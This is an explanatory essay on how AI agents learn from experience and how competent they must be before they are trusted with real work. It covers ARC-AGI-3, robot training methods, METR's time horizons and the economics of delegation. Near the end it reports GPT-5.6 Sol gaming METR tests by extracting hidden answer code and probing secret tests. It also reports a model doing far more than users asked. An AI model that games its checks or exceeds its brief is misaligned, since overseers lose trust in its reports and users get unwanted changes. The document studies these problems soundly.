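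Smaller models provide some evidence that skill in one domain doesn't automatically carry over to others. Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the interactive games. A model can evidently be good at working out a rule from examples but very bad at discovering one by trial and error.

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. The games also do not account for the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% result cost about $340 a game, while human testers earned roughly $13 to $21 for each game they tried. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

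### How much of today's breadth is transfer?

Most of the breadth of present systems probably comes from human data. A shop agent built on a language model has information about customs forms because people wrote about them, and it could not have learned this from selling mugs within one country. SIMA 2 also suggests that breadth comes from human data, since the most obvious change from SIMA 1 was the addition of a model trained on a very broad range of material.

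*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models reason well only where they have plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check answers, so their reasoning is tied to what they know. This looked convincing when every model scored below 1% on its games, but it looks much less convincing now that scores have risen. The games are unpublished and have no words, so models have very little knowledge to draw on.

Human data alone can't easily explain the improvement either. The models that failed in March had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which did not change much by September. The later models must have learned to explore, keep track of what they had tried and revise wrong guesses from something else. Reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks is the obvious candidate and practice on very similar games is another, but the laboratories have published too little about their training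 to show how much each contributed.

The two sources are also hard to separate because what a model learns from pre-training on human text carries over to new jobs too. Advocates of learning from experience need to show, more narrowly, that an agent gets better at a new job because of the results of its actions in old ones. XLand showed this inside one simulated world, and the mathematics experiments gave weaker evidence of it for language models. To test it properly, a laboratory could take two copies of one pre-trained model, train one on outcomes in fifty unrelated jobs, and then give both a job that didn't exist when the pre-training data was collected. Comparing how many days each copy needed to become competent would measure transfer directly.

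The evidence so far suggests that the trained copy would carry over good working habits, such as testing a guess with little effort before relying on it. It would probably know no more than the other copy about who buys books.

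## What changes when the agent must act in the physical world?

So far the shop agent has needed only a screen and a keyboard. If the shopkeeper also wants it to pack the mugs, it has to control a robot, and it can no longer practise cheaply.

### Why robots start from imitation

Language models could learn from text already on the internet. There is no comparably large record of how people move when they pack boxes or fold shirts, so robot companies have to make their own. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, first tried to buy recordings. According to its *Introducing Index*, sellers couldn't supply enough, so it built an app that collects them directly from people. The Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that the collection grows by about 35 minutes every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording at once. But videos of people's hands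 don't include commands for a robot's motors.

Trial and error is also slow for robots. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its training questions. A robot takes two or three minutes to pack a phone into its box, so one robot working day and night would need about 25 years to make that many attempts. It would also break some phones, and someone would have to empty the box and put everything back after each attempt. A robot that starts with some skill from demonstrations wastes far fewer attempts.

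### From camera images to motor commands

Most of the leading robots now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe one that the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters. Most of them come from Gemma 3, an open Google model that had already learned from pictures and text, and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the movements. The robot repeats four steps:

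1. It sends the model its recent camera images, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen".
2. A second model of the same design picks the next subtask, such as opening the fridge door. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards.
3. The action expert produces an action chunk, which is a short sequence of joint movements.
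4. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new images and starts again.

The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. Training takes a recorded chunk $a^1$, mixes it with random numbers $a^0$, and teaches the network which way leads from the noise to the recording:

$$a^w = (1-w)\,a^0 + w\,a^1, \qquad \text{direction to predict} = a^1 - a^0$$

Suppose the recorded angle of one joint is 30 degrees and the random number is -10. At $w = 0.5$, the mixture is 10 degrees, and the network should predict +40, the recorded angle minus the random number. In use, the network starts from new random numbers and follows its own predictions in small steps until it has a usable movement. This lets it produce one of several good movements instead of their average, which would knock over a vase if half the demonstrators had reached to the left of it and half to the right.

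Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot's arms by remote control while the robot records its camera images, joint positions and commands. Training then works as in any other imitation learning.

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that demonstrations can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. The main reason is that errors compound. For example, a misplaced gripper can move a cup to a position that the demonstrations don't include.

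### Recap: corrections and practice

Physical Intelligence's answer is a method called Recap, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used to train the model of that name. It works like this:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A value function trains on all the attempts so far and learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot finishes.
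3. The method labels each action as good or bad, depending on how it changed that prediction. Human corrections always count as good.
4. The robot's model trains on all the actions, including the bad ones, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, its developers set the label to "good".

The calculation in step 3 is simple. Let $V$ be minus the predicted number of steps left. Each step costs 1, so the advantage of the next $N$ steps is

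$$A = -N + V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose a robot making espresso is predicted to need 1,000 more steps when it reaches for the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. It spends 50 steps, or one second, grasping it at a bad angle, and the prediction rises to 1,300 steps. The advantage is $-50 - 1300 + 1000 = -350$. A good grasp that leaves 900 steps gets +50. The bad grasp therefore receives the penalty, even if the robot fails only later, when the portafilter won't fit into the machine.

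Using labels also avoids having to compute the probability of each action, which the policy gradient described earlier needs and flow matching doesn't readily provide. Amin and colleagues adapted PPO to work around this, but with the same T-shirt data, their version completed far fewer folds per hour than Recap.

All of these results come from real robots:

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
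|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 50% more completed per hour, over 90% success |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | More than twice as many per hour, about half as many failures |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than twice as many per hour, about half as many failures, over 90% success |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 seconds | Twice as many per hour, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

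The robots also kept working for long periods. One folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours straight according to the paper, but the company's announcement gives its hours as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, a span of 18 hours.

The T-shirt experiment is the best evidence that the robots learned from outcomes, because it used no corrections. It took only two rounds of 300 attempts, while the boxes took 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. With the boxes, the robot also got slower after the first round before it got faster. In a stricter test on a single orange T-shirt, the model often folded the shirt with its collar facing down before practice, but two rounds without corrections raised its success rate to 97%.

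The reward was grounded, but people still had to judge every attempt and reset the table. The robots also did little deliberate exploring, so they would probably never find a good way of folding unless a demonstrator showed it or they happened on it by chance.

### Fleets that practise together

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, spread this practice over 16 two-armed robots. The robots worked on eight tasks for four hours, about 60 robot-hours in all, and their results were used to train one shared model. On tasks of three to five minutes, such as brewing tea, the model's average score reached 0.91, compared with 0.68 after demonstrations alone and 0.77 with the team's version of Recap. These scores average the steps of a task and give half marks for a step that needed a second try, so 0.91 isn't the share of tasks completed.

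*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots and no human corrections once practice began. When a robot fails, the method takes up to three seconds of video from just before the failure and finds the most similar moments in the fleet's successful attempts. The shared model then trains more often on what the robots did at those moments. This is still imitation, but the robots imitate their own attempts, selected by whether they succeeded.

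| Task | People operating the robots | Before fleet practice | After fleet practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone (96 robots) | 75.0% | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone (16 robots) | 71.7% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Average of five tasks | 80.6% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

These are strong results, from 120 attempts per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. They show that the skill transfers to another robot of the same model, but not that it transfers to another factory. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the people worked the robot's grippers by remote control, which is much clumsier than using their own hands.

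Practice on one task can also help a general model. π0.7 trained partly on recordings of robots that had each learned a single task through reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues report that it matched these specialists at tasks such as making espresso, without further training on those tasks.

### Practising in simulation first

Failure has few consequences in simulation, and many simulations can run at once. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a movement controller that trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then ran on real humanoid robots. Even at real-time speed, that many environments would produce about 23 years of practice every hour.

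No simulator matches a real floor or motor exactly, so Figure varied the simulated conditions from one environment to the next, a method called domain randomization. A controller that can walk with many different amounts of friction has a good chance of coping with the real amount. In January 2026, Figure demonstrated the controller on a real robot. Ngo (2026) reports in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* that the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 separate actions and no human help. Only the movement controller had learned purely in simulation. The company's demonstration also doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

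Simulation works better for moving around than for handling things. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), points out that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. Handling also involves contact forces, so to learn to pack mugs in simulation, the agent would need a simulator that modeled the grip of its fingers and the crumpling of the packing paper fairly accurately. Generated worlds like Genie's model these less accurately than an ordinary physics simulator does.

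### Letting a digital agent call robot skills

Another approach leaves the decisions to a general language model and gives it robot movements as tools. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, August 2026) calls such a system an Embodied Task Agent. A planner chooses one tool, such as moving the gripper to a point, and an interface checks the request and carries it out. The planner must then look at the scene again before it may change anything else. This rule keeps the agent from, for example, continuing to pack a mug it has dropped, but it also makes the agent slow, because it has to stop and plan after every movement.

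The benchmark figures all come from simulation. In a stripped-down version with three tools, the planner could look, mark a point in an image and move the gripper. The team tested three OpenAI models on 130 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

| Planner | Solved on the first attempt | Solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21 of 130 | 62 of 130 |
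| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58 of 130 | 83 of 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 of 130 | 117 of 130 |

None of these planners was trained on the tasks, so Sol's 92 first-attempt successes are remarkable. The figure of 117 is less relevant to a shop, where a second attempt can't undo damage from the first, such as a broken mug.

The full system has 44 tools, but with Luna as its planner it succeeded in only 56 of 400 attempts (14%), and in 1 of 100 on the long tasks. Most failures were timeouts. Luna had a similar success rate, 16%, on first attempts with three tools, although the two sets of tasks differ. A better planner seems to matter much more than having more tools.

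Chen and colleagues also let the agent write lessons from its own attempts, but no lesson passed their tests. In one experiment, instructions taken from a successful run reduced its successes from 4 in 30 to 1 in 30. Notes helped the customer-service agents described earlier, but here they mostly added checks that used up the time.

The hardware evidence is two recordings of a robot arm, and there is no success rate for real tasks yet. One recording shows the arm moving a sponge onto a tray. The other shows it picking up a pepper, but doesn't clearly show it putting the pepper in the basket. The real depth cameras missed parts of the scene that the simulated ones had captured, and some movements triggered the arm's safety stop.

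### Unfamiliar homes and working factories

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review, the broadest independent assessment, found robots doing commercial work where the job was simple or the surroundings could be arranged to suit them. Warehouse picking robots were over 99% reliable, and one company's robots had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. In tests, robots folded basic laundry and tidied bedrooms reasonably well, including in some homes that were new to them. But no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen, and cooking a simple meal or assembling IKEA furniture was still at an early research stage.

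Figure ran the largest recent test in unfamiliar homes, using its own robots. In September 2026, they tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere, but Figure had collected no data in the homes and made no adjustments for them. Tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and an attempt at any chore failed if a person had to step in for safety even once.

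*机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Ifanr (爱范儿), reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. The same design without pre-training on recordings of people had a 9% success rate. If each chore had a 56% chance of success and failures were independent, a robot would complete all three in about 18% of homes.

Sunday Robotics reports a far higher figure, 99.1%, for folding laundry in homes its robot had never entered. But laundry is the only chore the company considers reliable, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), and the robot is still learning to vacuum and make coffee. Both companies ran their own tests. A robot that folds clothes also faces less variety than one that has to find toys under a sofa as well.

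Factory pilots have run longer, but in more predictable places. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in 2025, in which a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage for the pilot. The figures don't include how often people had to help the robot.

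When companies mention human help, their robots still need it regularly. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports the company's figure that a robot at a commercial laundry worked by itself 92% of the time, so it needed help for nearly five minutes of every hour. 1X plans to let owners of its home robot NEO book a remote human operator for chores it can't yet do.

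### Do physical trials set a speed limit?

Robots can't practise faster than real time, but they can still improve fairly quickly at short tasks they can repeat. Recap, which starts from demonstrations, improved T-shirt folding with 600 attempts. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that minutes or hours of practice on real robots made the most delicate stages of four tasks up to three times faster.

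Using more robots also lets an agent start learning from rare mistakes sooner. If a mistake happens once in 1,000 attempts at packing a phone, one robot would make it about every 42 hours, while a fleet of 96 would make it about every 26 minutes and could start learning from it the same day. In the 96-robot experiment, a hardware fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time.

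Human labor is a more immediate limit. If 96 robots each finish an attempt every two and a half minutes, people have to judge about 38 results and reset as many tables every minute. Fleet practice no longer needs new demonstrations, but this work still grows with the number of robots. Automatic checks and robots that reset their own tables would help, and both seem achievable for a job like packing boxes.

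However, a larger fleet can't shorten the wait for a single result. If the agent wraps a mug badly, it may find out only when the customer complains a week later. Simulation can shorten the wait only if it correctly predicts which mugs will break in the post.

Robots can also improve through means other than physical trials. Figure's increase from 9% to 56% came from recordings of people, and the task training was the same in both cases. For coping with unfamiliar homes, the supply of varied human data may currently matter more than the pace of robot practice, since 96 robots packing the same phone in one building learn very little about home kitchens. That could change once robots work in thousands of different homes.

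## How well must an agent perform before it can be given consequential work?

Suppose the agent has been writing good product descriptions, and the shopkeeper wonders whether to let it pay suppliers too. The shopkeeper needs to know how often the agent would get a payment wrong and how much a wrong payment would cost. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is no help here, since nobody can calculate it.

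### Competence and permission

The best-known scheme for grading AI systems is Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It grades performance and generality separately. In the definitions that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes, performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. The performance levels above "no AI" are:

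| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo performs at the Virtuoso level, but only in Go. The general systems of around 2024 only reached the Emerging level, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

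Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on another scale, which runs from a tool that a person controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system's place on this scale does not affect its grade for performance or generality.

Competence and autonomy should be kept separate because competence is what a system can do, while autonomy is what somebody allows it to do unsupervised. A new accountant may know far more about tax than the shopkeeper and still need a signature for large payments. A standing order at the bank pays the rent every month without supervision, though it has no competence. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a rival scheme with numerical thresholds, also separates the two. Its lowest level, scripted automation, requires an autonomy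 score of at least 0.95 on its fixed workflows, but the next level, a language-model agent, requires only 0.5 on its tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues divide generality into only two categories, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, which has five levels based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on Morris and colleagues' scheme by listing the mental abilities a general system should share with people.

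None of this settles the question about suppliers, because an agent could outperform 90% of bookkeepers on average and still send money to the wrong account once a month.

### Measuring competence in hours

METR, a non-profit research group in California that tests AI systems, measures competence by the length of the tasks an agent can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced this measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

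1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

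Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The fit chooses $\alpha$, which is higher for more capable agents, and $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. With $\alpha = 4.9$ and $\beta = 0.7$, this is $2^7 = 128$ minutes. At 80% the left side is $\log 4 \approx 1.386$, so the horizon is $2^{(4.9-1.386)/0.7} \approx 32$ minutes, or a quarter as long.

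The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long an experienced employee would need.

At an agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success also varies widely between tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, giving the agent three attempts raises its chance of at least one success from 50% to only 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if every task had an even chance on each attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems, where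 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had identical results. The shopkeeper can therefore often learn from a few trials of a routine job whether the agent will always succeed at it, always fail, or have mixed results.

The human times are much less certain than the formula suggests. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Improvements of the same proportion can also differ in difficulty. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

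By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tasks they used as far longer and more open-ended.

### How small errors add up

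Suppose the shop's yearly accounts take 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If every step is necessary and nobody repairs an error, the accounts come out right with a probability of

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To get the whole job right 99% of the time, the agent could afford only about one error in 10,000 steps.

Repairing errors before they do any harm helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent finds and fixes half its errors, 0.5% of steps leave an error and the accounts are right 61% of the time. If it fixes nine out of ten, they are right 90% of the time. The agent can fix a wrong entry in a spreadsheet, but it usually can't undo a payment that has already left the bank.

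Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. The 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

$$p(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}} \qquad\qquad T_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}$$

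An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it finishes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon, and its 99.9% horizon is about a seven-hundredth.

In this model, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors cuts its failure rate to a tenth and makes all its horizons ten times as long. The 80% horizon is still about a third of the 50% horizon, and that ratio changes only if the failure rate changes during the task. For example, a programming agent might catch more errors as it builds up a set of tests, or fewer as its context fills with old messages.

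### Do real agents fail at a constant rate?

The first data fitted Ord's model fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of a quarter instead of the predicted third. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where the model implies about 6%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, although Ord noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

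Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, $p(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls during a task if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. He concludes that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong.

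The choice of curve matters most for the high success rates that serious work requires. For the agent above, with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, the three curves give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 41 minutes | 111 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve, $\beta = 0.7$ | 32 minutes | 81 seconds |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 19 minutes | 7 seconds |

In Hamilton's own fits the disagreement was even larger. The Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic curve's, though both curves fitted the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to estimate them.

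Ord's change of mind may have been premature. Suppose an agent has a constant 10% chance of failing each hour on half of all tasks, and a constant 50% chance on the other half. In the first hour, 30% of attempts fail. Most of those failures are on the harder tasks, so the remaining attempts are mostly on the easier ones, and only 24% of them fail in the second hour. The failure rate appears to fall even though it hasn't changed for any task.

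*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a time-horizon curve isn't enough to tell this from a real decline in the failure rate, but that repeated attempts might be. If failure rates are constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. In the example, both figures are 53%. Zhao found no model in METR's data whose failure rate clearly fell. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, it seemed to rise.

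That result depends on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify, such as long tasks having the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones. In the newer release, the apparent rise disappears for all ten of the strongest models if the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to settle this.

Ord's rule therefore works for rough conversion between 50% and 80% horizons, but no curve gives a trustworthy 99% horizon. A shopkeeper who needs 99% reliability has to measure it on the job. That takes about 300 successes in a row, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would achieve this only about 5% of the time.

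### When delegation pays

How much reliability is enough depends on the job. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success and $V$ the value of a success, such as the wages it saves. Someone checks the work at a cost of $C$, and the check misses a share $u$ of the failures. A failure that gets through costs $L$. If the check finds a failure, the shopkeeper throws the work away and does the job by hand, as before. The average gain from delegating is

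$$pV - (1-p)\,uL - C$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{C + uL}{V + uL}$$

Suppose the agent drafts code for a new discount system. A working draft saves $200 of a programmer's time, and testing and reviewing the code costs $30. The check misses 5% of failures, and a missed bug costs $400 in lost sales before the shopkeeper restores the old version. The agent then needs to succeed only 23% of the time for the shop to break even, and one that succeeds half the time gains the shop $60 per job.

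Now suppose the agent pays suppliers. Each payment saves $5 of the shopkeeper's time, but a wrong one loses $4,000 for good.

| Job | Value of success | Cost of check | Failures missed | Cost of a missed failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | $200 | $30 | 5% | $400 | 23% |
| Payments, no check | $5 | $0 | 100% | $4,000 | 99.9% |
| Payments, quick check | $5 | $2 | 10% | $4,000 | 99.3% |
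| Payments of up to $50, no check | $5 | $0 | 100% | $50 | 91% |

Without a check, the agent must make fewer than one mistake in 800 payments, and the shopkeeper would have to watch about 2,400 correct ones to be reasonably sure of that. A more careful check that still cost $2 but missed only 1% of mistakes would lower the required success rate to 93%. If the check cost $5, as much as making the payment by hand, no success rate would be high enough. Capping the payments at $50 is much easier. The same agent can therefore be given more autonomy in one job than in another, even if it is equally competent at both.

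One weakness of the rule is that it relies on averages. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $40,000 has the same average cost as losing $40 for certain, but only the $40,000 loss could close the shop. Many copies of one agent may also make the same mistake on the same day.

Benchmarks are also a poor source for $p$, because success rates differ greatly by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake. The shopkeeper can therefore learn more from METR's time horizons about drafting code than about moving money.

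### How far the money goes

The delegation rule treats a job as either done or not done, but some work, such as making a website load faster, can always be taken further. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and the person for larger ones.

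Suppose a programmer can make the shop's website 1% faster for every $100. An agent makes it 3% faster for the first $100, reaches 5% after $500 and then gets stuck. The agent's expenditure horizon is $500, because the programmer would also reach 5% for that amount. Running the agent again wouldn't help much, since it would mostly look for the same kinds of improvement.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two regular contributors estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave AI agents more than $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up in a second test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The highest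 expenditure horizon was about $3,300, compared with the estimated $250,000 of work that people had put into the contest.

These figures are rough and out of date, since METR didn't test Claude Opus 5 or any later model. The agents spent most of their money on experiments. A better setup could have made these cheaper, but METR doubts that this would have changed the horizons much. The measure requires a score that improves fairly smoothly, and it doesn't cover people and agents working together. It is also undefined if an agent outperforms people at every budget. In another note, METR (2026) says that spending can be ignored when more of it barely changes the score.

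### What a year of work adds

An agent could have a long time horizon and a high expenditure horizon and still be bad at running a shop for a year. It would also need to be good at several things that these measures mostly leave out:

- **Noticing that a plan has failed.** If advertisements cost $50 a day and bring in no customers, the agent loses $700 by stopping after two weeks and $18,250 by stopping after a year. No test fails on the day the plan goes wrong, so the agent should decide at the start what result would make it stop.
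- **Handling unclear goals.** METR designs its tasks to have clear success criteria. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that in real workplaces goals can change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. An instruction to raise the yearly profit leaves open whether the agent may drop the potter who has supplied the shop for ten years.
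- **Managing resources.** Few of METR's tasks require an agent to make a limited resource last. In the shop, an agent that spends the whole year's advertising budget by June has nothing left for Christmas.
- **Knowing when to ask.** A question is worth asking if the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of the interruption. If a $1,000 order has a 2% chance of being a complete waste, the expected loss is $20, which easily justifies $5 of the shopkeeper's time. But if the agent wrongly puts that chance at 0.1%, it expects to lose only $1 and places the order without asking.

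## How close are today's agents to that level on digital work?

The shopkeeper could already delegate much of the shop's programming to an agent. Whether to delegate marketing or disputes with suppliers depends largely on who checks the results. There is still little evidence that an agent could run the whole shop for a year.

### Software tasks with a clear test

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. As Lee explains, METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to find its upper limit, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, the limit of what METR could measure reliably.

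Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks in their November update and found that the relevant abilities were still improving rapidly but were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the time horizon in METR's original chart doubled every four months. At the more recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. If agents can do one day's work in January, they would be able to do two working weeks' worth by the next January.

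Cheating is one reason why measurement is getting harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

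| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the agent, which might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It thought Sol was not far ahead of the best models, based on other test results and the long-term trend. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

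Cheating matters to the shopkeeper because it makes failures look like successes. In the earlier example, the agent needed to succeed only 23% of the time to be worth using for code, because tests and a review missed just 5% of its failures. If it learned to fool them half the time, it would need to succeed 58% of the time:

$$p > \frac{30 + 0.5 \times 400}{200 + 0.5 \times 400} = 0.575$$

The best agents are already good enough to use for self-contained software jobs with tests that the agent can't see or change, including some jobs that would take a person more than a day.

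### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update also included tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The summary also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a test meets a minimum standard but researchers still wouldn't want to use it. That is fast improvement for one year, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

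A model can also be very good at solving a problem but bad at working out which problem the user wanted solved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback about GPT-6.2 Astra for this reason. The model also often does more than the user asked for, so the shopkeeper might ask for a better photograph of one mug and get a redesigned website. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits METR's results.

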